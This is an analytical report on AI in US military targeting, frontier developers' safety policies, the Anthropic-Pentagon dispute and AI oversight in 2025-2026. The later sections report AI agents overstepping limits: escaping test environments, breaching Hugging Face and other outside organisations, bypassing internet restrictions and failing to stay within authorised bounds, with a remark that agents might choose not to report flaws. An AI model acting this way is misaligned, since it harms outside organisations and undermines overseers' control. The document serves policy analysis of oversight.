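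Automation bias can remove much of the benefit of having a human reviewer. If a list contains 100 errors, a reviewer who examines every case and spots 80% of the errors misses 20. If the same reviewer trusts the software and approves half the cases without examining them, about 60 errors remain. The official procedure, in which a person approves every target, is the same in both cases.

War on the Rocks describes automation bias as well documented in research on human-machine teams but cites no particular study. It predicts that fluent language models will make the problem worse, which is plausible because a well-written paragraph about a building may seem more certain than a blurry picture of it with a box around it.

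The evidence from the two wars is suggestive at best, because an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds may trust the software too much, be under orders to hurry, or care little about mistakes. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by giving analysts the same cases with and without a machine's recommendation and counting how often they accept the wrong answer. Commanders could also add a few known errors to each list, such as a hospital labelled as a barracks, and see whether reviewers catch them. This would require few resources and would show whether human review was working before a real mistake killed anyone.

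### Can AI make targeting more careful?

CSIS gives good reasons to think that if software gathers the data, people will have more time to consider whether a target is what it seems. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, the programme behind the software, said people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

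Software can also keep checking old targets after people have lost interest in them. A program that compared each new satellite image with the military's records might have detected the football pitch in Minab. Maven's map can mark schools and hospitals as no-strike zones, but this helps only if a person or program has recorded that a building is a school. Palantir's new feature is a step in this direction, but it would have been more useful before the war.

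But commanders can also use the saved time to cut staff or attack more targets. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. On Cukor's figures, 2,000 people who spend 3% of their time on analysis do as much analysis as 60 people working on it full-time. Twenty people could not do that much even if software did all the gathering. Cukor's percentages are rough, and Maven does some of the analysis itself, but people probably do less analysis than before.

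In Iran, the military seems to have used much of the gain to increase speed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that the main purpose of these systems at present is to generate as many high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused the pace and scale of strikes with military success. The war was still going on almost nine months after it began.

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this on what the software lets users do, such as checking the AI's labels, and does not compare error rates. The 18th Airborne comparison does not show that quality is preserved either, because a small team can match a large one's output and still make more mistakes.

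In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia after its introduction there in December 2017. He also reports that during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The software apparently recognised a vehicle correctly, but the detection gave the commander no information about who was inside.

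Shabibi's title says that civilian harm increased when Maven arrived, but this does not show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used its algorithms is classified, and other changes in the campaign could have raised the toll. Researchers would need to compare similar strikes planned with and without AI to find out whether it makes targeting more careful. The Pentagon is best placed to make that comparison because it has strike records that outsiders lack.

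## Developers' safety commitments under rivalry and military pressure

Anthropic and its main rivals each have their own rules about when a model is too dangerous to build or release. The rules are largely voluntary, so a company can rewrite them much faster than a government can change a law. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development because it feared that less careful companies would overtake it. That same week the Pentagon, whose targeting software includes Anthropic's model Claude, was pressing the company to lift two limits on Claude's military use.

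### What the companies may do when a rival is close

A competitor clause in a developer's safety policy lets the developer lower its safeguards, or continue without them, because of what a rival has done. OpenAI's clause is in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide which dangerous capabilities call for extra protection. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

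Under the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders decide on safety recommendations and a committee of its board oversees them, so no outsider has to agree that these conditions are met. Public acknowledgment is therefore the most useful condition, because outsiders would at least know that there is a decision to examine.

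Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the whole policy, concluded that the policy "isn't much of a commitment" and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to the most dangerous category of capabilities.

The condition about overall risk makes sense for misuse. If anyone can already use a rival's unguarded model to design a pathogen, a second unguarded model adds less danger than the first did. But the same reasoning fails for misalignment, because a rival's misaligned system does not make OpenAI's any safer. Suppose each system has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, almost twice the risk from the rival's system alone. OpenAI could therefore meet the condition when relaxing a filter on biology questions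 but not when cutting the monitoring of its own agents.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists the situations in which the company must hold back and leaves it free to continue in all others. Its two strictest commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
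|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Its normal requirements apply | It must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Its normal requirements apply | It must match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | It may lower its requirements once the rival has released a high-risk system, under the four conditions | It has no duty to delay, but says it would "strongly consider" a pause |

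The last row describes the most likely situation in a race. The first commitment binds Anthropic only if it has "clear evidence" that it is ahead, and the second only if it has "strong evidence" about every relevant competitor's safeguards. One careless competitor would release Anthropic from the second commitment. If five rivals were close and each had an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, all five would have them only about a third of the time. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

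Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to catch up if a competitor introduces a much better individual safety measure at a cost Anthropic could match, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. This puts into writing what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also improve safety, because recruits and customers reward companies for responsible practices and rivals then copy those practices. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. This probably works best for inexpensive measures, because a long delay to a major model costs a company far more than losing a few recruits.

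Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. This was vaguer than OpenAI's approach and included no comparable list of conditions. Google DeepMind's chief executive has since joined Amodei in suggesting that no AI company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

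OpenAI may revise or drop its clause. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks, but by August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It was rewriting the framework because it had failed to contain its own model, rather than in response to a rival's release.

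### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic could not provide these in time, the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A later version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* applied a similar test to finished models. Anthropic could deploy or store a model if it was far enough from the danger thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place.

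Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that arrangement on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest requirements are now in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons.

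Anthropic mainly argues that this is a collective action problem. In its view, the danger to society depends on every developer, so if one company pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The company that paused can also no longer do safety research on the best models or influence policy. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for. It therefore relaxed its rule before the event meant to justify the change, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival's release.

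The argument depends on whether Anthropic's being among the leading developers makes AI development safer, and Anthropic is badly placed to judge this because it profits from believing it. Anthropic is right, though, that a pause by one company would gain little time if several others were weeks behind. A pledge to pause only if competitors did the same would have dealt with this problem. The commitment about competitors with strong safeguards is close to such a pledge, so Anthropic gave up only the duty to stop when others don't.

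The other reason, less obvious and perhaps better, is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a threshold. As GovAI's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, a declaration could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Some evidence suggests that this pressure was growing. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about misalignment risks, not a pause, and Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks anyway.

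The same timing supports a less charitable reading, that Anthropic removed the pledge just as keeping it was about to become a serious burden. Both readings could be true. An incentive to misreport test results is a defect in a safety rule, but Anthropic could also have fixed it by keeping the penalty and letting an outside body decide when a model had reached a threshold.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, takes significant responsibility for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He also concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself, and that Anthropic was to blame for this impression. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, examines how far the company broke promises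 and how far it benefited from people's belief in them. Employees may have joined, and legislators may have held back, because they thought the pledge was firmer than it was.

The Pentagon probably did not cause the change, even though Amodei met Defense Secretary Hegseth on the day the new policy took effect. Anthropic's board must approve any revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, and rewriting and approving such a document takes more than a few days. The policy cites competition between developers as the reason for the change and does not mention the military. Fear of authoritarian rivals may still have been a background factor, since Amodei argues against a general pause partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

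### Oversight added and removed

Version 3.0 also created new forms of oversight. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It aims to have outsiders review these reports. A separate roadmap sets goals such as "eyes on everything", which would mean logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for sabotage or dangerous behaviour. This monitoring would be unusually broad, but Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

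Later revisions moved in both directions:

| Version | Change to oversight |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | Ends the duty to pause, adds Risk Reports |
| 3.1, April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public report, but guarantees the full version to only 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

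The rewrite therefore replaced a rule about when to stop with rules about what to disclose. Employees, investors and governments can act on a worrying report, but disclosure protects people only if someone does. The old pledge was supposed to work even when nobody outside the company was paying attention.

In November 2026, Anthropic chose to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security, though no incident had prompted it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The decision depended on the judgement of the people in charge at the time, who could decide the opposite next year.

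### A threshold crossed in November 2026

Whether the two strictest commitments apply depends on how Anthropic defines "highly capable". Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. For example, if developers normally used three times as much computing power each year and made their methods three times as efficient, the overall improvement would be ninefold. Two such years would multiply to 81, so progress would double if a single year brought an 81-fold improvement. This is a much higher bar than doubling each researcher's output. In July Anthropic also specified that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research dramatically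 but other obstacles kept the overall pace constant. That is a defensible way to detect runaway acceleration, but the company could depend heavily on AI to do research, and need to monitor it closely, without reaching the threshold.

METR examined Anthropic's position with unusual access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

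METR published this on 5 November. Five days later, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current ones. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the disclosure, says that this model had not met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading.

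The declaration is some evidence for the argument about incentives. Once declaring that a threshold had been reached no longer risked an automatic pause, Anthropic did so before any single model had clearly reached it. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose such things, so the new policy may not fully explain the declaration.

But the declaration also seems to have had few automatic consequences. The first commitment would require Anthropic to delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close to a similar model, which is hard to imagine while OpenAI is releasing models of comparable strength. The second would require a delay only if Anthropic had strong evidence that every competitor close to such a model could contain the risk. Admitting that a model is dangerous is therefore much less burdensome for Anthropic than it was under the old policy, and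 a reader of the prospectus learns about the danger without being able to count on a particular response.

### Days of testing instead of months

Developers can weaken a safety policy without changing its text by giving testers less time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside testers had to examine new models from months to days. A GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that OpenAI published its revised framework, with the competitor clause, shortly after these reports.

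OpenAI answered that it had become more efficient, partly through automated tests. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the revised framework relies more on these tests to keep up with faster releases, though the company says it has not abandoned human-led testing. This answer is partly reasonable, because a program can run thousands of known test questions overnight, and having people run them more slowly has no safety benefit.

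A simple model shows how much efficiency would have to improve. Suppose that testers are equally likely to discover a hidden dangerous capability on any day, and that they need 60 days on average. The chance of finding it within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/60). Testers would find it about 95% of the time in six months, but only about 11% of the time in one week. If automation made each day ten times as productive, they would find it about 69% of the time in a week, still well short of 95%. The gain may be smaller for the capabilities that matter most, because engineers can automate a test only after someone has thought of it.

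Commercial competition probably explains the shorter testing periods better than any war or national emergency does. OpenAI and its rivals release models every few months, and a company may lose customers with each week it spends testing. Anonymous testers can also report their own deadlines more reliably than the reasons for them.

Anthropic's experience shows that more frequent testing can make tests worse. Its first policy required a full round of evaluations every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late and admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the old schedule forced its teams to prioritize frequency over quality. The change formally relaxed the rule, but it may have improved the evaluations if the teams used the extra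 time as Anthropic said they would.

Outside evaluators now sometimes get much more access than testers had in 2025. For its November review, METR saw a private version of the Risk Report and much other unpublished data. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had supplied test scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which was embarrassing for the company because its chief executive was calling for a slower pace.

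As a condition of access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information in METR's post, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. His reason is plausible, but a company could use it to hide almost anything about its research.

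Thorough review is slow as well. METR published its conclusions about the models of 15 July 113 days later, and Anthropic released a newer model within the week. Reviewers could keep up by working inside the company continuously, and Anthropic has begun working with such embedded evaluators. Otherwise, outsiders will have to either review new models quickly or publish thorough reports on models that are already out of date.

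### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic would not accept the "any lawful use" terms of the Pentagon's January strategy without two limits. It would let the military use Claude for most purposes, including intelligence work and planning, but not for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Greek Courier (2026) reported that the dispute was already under way when Amodei went to the Pentagon on 24 February.

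Anthropic and the Pentagon did not reach an agreement. Within days, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. In procurement law, this term means the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system the government buys. The label can exclude a company from defence contracts and from other contractors' defence work. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time, and other suppliers had done so by May.

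The Pentagon allowed exceptions for critical missions, and American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. The exceptions were sensible, since removing software from a targeting system mid-campaign could be dangerous. But they are hard to reconcile with the designation, because a department that feared Anthropic might subvert its systems would have removed Claude from critical missions first.

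Anthropic sued in March. It filed in two courts because the government had relied on two procurement laws. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither settled whether the government may use a law about sabotage against an American company that disagrees with it over contract terms.

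The Pentagon's main argument was that no supplier should be able to halt a military operation. Elected leaders and the officers under them answer for decisions in war, and Congress and the courts decide what is lawful. If a commander has built a plan around Claude, a company executive who thinks a strike breaches the contract should not be able to switch Claude off halfway through, just as an aircraft manufacturer doesn't choose which targets its aircraft bomb. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are also vague, and an officer can't call the company's lawyers whenever a case is unclear.

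This is a good argument against a supplier's right to interrupt service but a weaker one against limits that both sides know about beforehand. A contract could forbid Anthropic from cutting off access during an operation and leave any disagreement to a court afterwards. The Pentagon could also avoid depending on one company by using several, as it soon did. A model also differs from an aircraft because nobody can yet fully specify how it will behave. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that current models were not reliable enough, and a manufacturer is entitled to say that about its own product.

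The dispute was about limits on what a customer may do with a working model, not about safety evaluations, which test how the model behaves. The Pentagon could have deployed Claude with or without testing it, whether or not it accepted Anthropic's two limits. The demand for "any lawful use" did not require Anthropic to cancel any evaluations. Anthropic also distinguishes between the two in its own documents, as its Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks and leaves most questions of use to a separate usage policy.

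Safety monitoring is still affected indirectly. A supplier that enforces limits has a reason to watch how customers use its model, and may notice other problems. If every lawful use is allowed, the supplier has less reason to look, and on a classified network it may be unable to. The limit on autonomous weapons also depended on a judgement about reliability, which evaluations are supposed to inform, so overriding the limit means overriding that judgement. Other developers have seen what can happen to a company that tells the Pentagon its product is unfit for some purpose. They may become less willing to report bad test results, though this would be very hard to observe.

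### What the Defense Production Act could compel

During the dispute the Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to direct industry towards military needs. The threat seemed inconsistent with designating Claude's maker a danger to national defence, because it implied that Claude was essential to that defence.

The Act's best-known power lets the President require a company to accept government orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers'. The Pentagon could probably have used this power to obtain Claude in the form Anthropic already sold, and could have made Anthropic serve it first if computing capacity was short. A company that wilfully disobeys can face criminal penalties. The Act also protects companies that comply from other customers' claims over late deliveries.

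It is much less clear that the Act could have removed the two limits. Under the regulations, a supplier may refuse a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could plausibly argue that its usage limits were such terms. The government could plausibly reply that the phrase refers to prices and payment, and that a supplier could otherwise avoid the law by writing its objections into a standard contract.

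Compelling Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests would be harder still. Suppliers may also refuse orders for products they do not supply, and a retrained model looks more like a new product than faster delivery of an old one. Engineers who disagreed could resign, and the Act gives the President no power to make them stay. Forced retraining might also raise free-speech objections, since it would require a company to change its model's responses.

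The Act contains no general power to waive safety tests, but it would affect testing through deadlines. A supplier that cannot fill a priority order by the requested date must offer the earliest date it can meet. If Anthropic included six weeks of evaluation in that date, officials could insist that the model was ready now, and the dispute would be over whether testing is part of making the product. A company that had publicly promised never to release a model without certain tests would have a stronger case than one whose policy let it skip them when a rival was close.

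The government can also use the Act to strengthen monitoring. Another part of the Act lets the President demand information from industry, and the Biden administration relied on that power for the reporting rule in Executive Order 14110.

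## AI oversight during the cyber emergencies of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the US government dismissed the board that was investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone networks. In spring 2026 the same administration expanded its testing of AI models, after Anthropic built one that was unusually good at hacking. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and both companies halted some of their work. President Trump refused to slow AI development, and in September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls.

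### The board that was investigating Salt Typhoon

The Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating how Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking group, got into the networks of at least nine telecommunications companies. President Biden created the board by executive order in 2021 and modelled it on the agency that investigates plane crashes. Its members came from government and industry, and they published what they learned from serious cyber incidents. In April 2024 the board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft for letting hackers into the email of senior US officials.

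On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, acting Homeland Security Secretary Benjamine Huffman dismissed the members of every advisory committee in his department (The Record, *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*). In his memo, he gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources" and invited the members to reapply (quoted in Nextgov/FCW, *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move*, 2025). Four Democratic senators later wrote that the dismissals had "effectively terminated" the Salt Typhoon review.

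Nothing has replaced the board. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, found that the department had still not announced new members 22 months later. The board had completed three reviews in just under three years, so it would probably have finished about two more in those 22 months.

The hacking emergency almost certainly did not cause the dismissal. Huffman's memo covered all the department's committees and would probably have gone out on the same day even without Salt Typhoon. The episode does show that investigating an intrusion by a hostile state did not protect people from dismissal.

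The old board also had weaknesses. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, and it could review only incidents that the President, the Homeland Security Secretary or the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assigned to it. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that it had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest. These are good reasons to change the board's rules and members, but they do not explain leaving it empty.

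*Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) points out that, as of 20 November 2026, the White House had no National Cyber Director and CISA had been without a leader since January 2025. Two bills would create a successor to the Cyber Safety Review Board that also investigates AI incidents. Senator Ed Markey proposed an independent board with subpoena power in September, and Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres proposed one inside CISA on 17 November. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the government's own AI agents. Both board bills expire if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027.

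### Mythos and the testing agreements of May 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The company gave access to selected private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government, so that they could protect their systems first. Ball and Frazier (2026) note in *Kicking the Tires* that outside tests supported Anthropic's claims, although some people dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities.

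Until then, the administration had mostly moved away from AI oversight. In January 2025, Trump rescinded Biden's order requiring companies to share safety-test results. Officials also renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and observers expected it to shift its focus from safety to accelerating AI development.

In early May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* describes this as a sharp change from an approach that put rapid innovation before guardrails in order to beat China.

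The change was real but smaller than that description suggests. CAISI had never stopped testing models, and had published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek. The new agreements are also voluntary. Biden's order was binding, but it required companies only to report their own results, whereas CAISI's staff can test the models themselves.

Mythos is the most likely cause of the expansion. The new agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, although the 2024 agreements show that the government did not need an emergency to begin testing. Some officials had also changed their tone. By June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had said that speed defines victory in AI, was worrying about "cyber weapons" such as Mythos. He said companies had to be "careful and thoughtful" about such models (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have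 a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

### The executive order of June 2026

Trump nearly signed an order on AI and cybersecurity in late May. Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had already invited AI executives when it abruptly postponed the signing. Trump signed an almost identical order on 2 June.

One of the few changes between the May draft and the signed order was how long the government would have with a new model. The draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

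*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to set up the process. They had to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important systems.

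Developers do not have to take part, and the order states that nothing in this process authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. Even if the NSA concludes that a model is extremely dangerous, the order gives it no power to stop the release.

The White House may have been serious even so. Ball and Frazier had argued in May that the President probably lacked the authority to compel testing. They doubted that the Defense Production Act's power to demand information could be used to make companies hand over a model. They recommended a voluntary test period of two or three weeks, which companies might accept to avoid stricter rules or blame for a cyberattack. Trump could have asked Congress for more power, though, and his order instead promised not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

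The benchmark also measures only how well a model can hack, not whether it might do so without permission. It is classified, so outside researchers cannot check its quality. White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments in the same month, which reduced what the public could learn about new models while the government was arranging to learn more. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August lawmakers were criticising the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

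### Did early access speed up deployment?

Early access probably sped up deployment to defenders and slowed it for everyone else. Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group instead of selling it to the public at once. The June order made this a general approach and directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate.

This is a reasonable exception to the rule that testing should come first. As Ball and Frazier point out, developers may understand what a model can do weeks or months before the people who have to defend against it. But a rural hospital has few staff who could notice an AI agent misbehaving on its network, and it might be using the model before anyone has much experience with it. The order directs agencies to protect the model's confidentiality and guard against insiders while the government has it, but does not require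 the hospital to monitor what the model does.

The order also sets no minimum time between access for trusted partners and release to the public. Suppose a hospital takes 60 days on average to fix a flaw. The formula for testers looking for a hidden capability, who also needed 60 days on average, then gives these results:

| Head start before public release | Flaws fixed | Flaws still open |
|---|---|---|
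| 14 days | 21% | 79% |
| 30 days | 39% | 61% |
| 90 days | 78% | 22% |

If the developer released the model two weeks after the hospital got it, attackers could use it to look for the remaining four-fifths of the flaws. The gap between the hospital's access and the release, whose length is unspecified, matters more to the hospital than the 30 days that industry and officials bargained over.

Hurried repairs can also cause damage. Over six days in November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed worldwide for most of a day, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures at every US airport, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking, and the NSA's classified network went down. Senator Mark Warner said the evidence so far pointed to "legitimate efforts to secure our systems", and blamed a rush to patch flaws that AI was exposing.

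Warner may be right, but the organisations' own explanations only partly support him. Microsoft traced its failure mainly to a defect in a July fix that its load tests had missed, and a company executive said AI tools had not caused it. The aviation agency's trouble began during work on a router, and the NSA cited routine maintenance. If AI did cause the rush, the emergency weakened the testing of ordinary software, and evaluating AI models would not reveal that. Hanson notes that no federal agency has published an account covering all the failures. The Cyber Safety Review Board might have written one, although it had never reviewed an accident.

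### The exemption for open-weight models

In early August the administration told AI companies that the voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. The June order did not contain this exemption, as it defines a covered model by its hacking ability, regardless of how the developer releases it.

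Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the decision in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that people will modify an open model within days, so a test of the original would soon be out of date and might give users false confidence. He also argues that reviews would burden small developers, and that China would gain if American open models became slower and more expensive to release. He adds that outside researchers can inspect an open model, and that a utility can run it without sending sensitive data to a supplier.

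These advantages of open models are real, but most are not reasons to skip a test. Nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, so advance warning is more important than it is for a closed model, which its developer can restrict or switch off when someone discovers a danger. Later modifications might make the open model more dangerous, but a test of the original would still give officials a rough idea of what attackers were about to obtain. Officials could avoid false confidence by not presenting the test as an approval.

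The argument about China is different because it concerns the harm from delay rather than the value of the test. The administration's reasons may not be the ones Oktenli gives, but the exemption is consistent with wanting to test dangerous models without slowing American companies.

### AI agents that reached outside systems

The incidents of summer 2026 posed a different problem, because nobody had told the agents to attack anyone outside the test. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also reported unauthorised actions by agents based on both companies'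 models. In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet.

By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This activity could include unsuccessful attempts, so the number of organisations broken into may be lower.

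Most of the known incidents happened during tests or training, not while customers were using the models. To measure how well a model can hack, testers have to let it attack realistic targets, and developers sometimes make it less likely to refuse. If the test environment has a gap, the model can end up attacking real systems.

### Pauses and halted evaluations

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had taken a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for deployment. According to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

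OpenAI paused again after an incident on 20 September. This pause also covered evaluations of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

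The incidents clearly caused these decisions. The companies acted within weeks of discovering the incidents, even though pausing delayed their work in a competitive market. They may also have had legal worries, besides those about safety. The June order had directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, though an accident during a test is not obviously a crime.

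Halting an evaluation prevents the test from harming anyone, but it also stops testers from learning about the model. This is sensible if the developer keeps the model out of use until testing can resume. If the developer releases the model or keeps using it internally, halting the evaluation has the same effect as cancelling it to save time. Building a more secure place to run the test is a better solution, though it takes longer than stopping the test.

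OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after a pause of less than two weeks in which it tightened its security and barred internet access. It also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. This method can find many weaknesses quickly, but it will probably miss some that the agents lack the skill to find or choose not to report.

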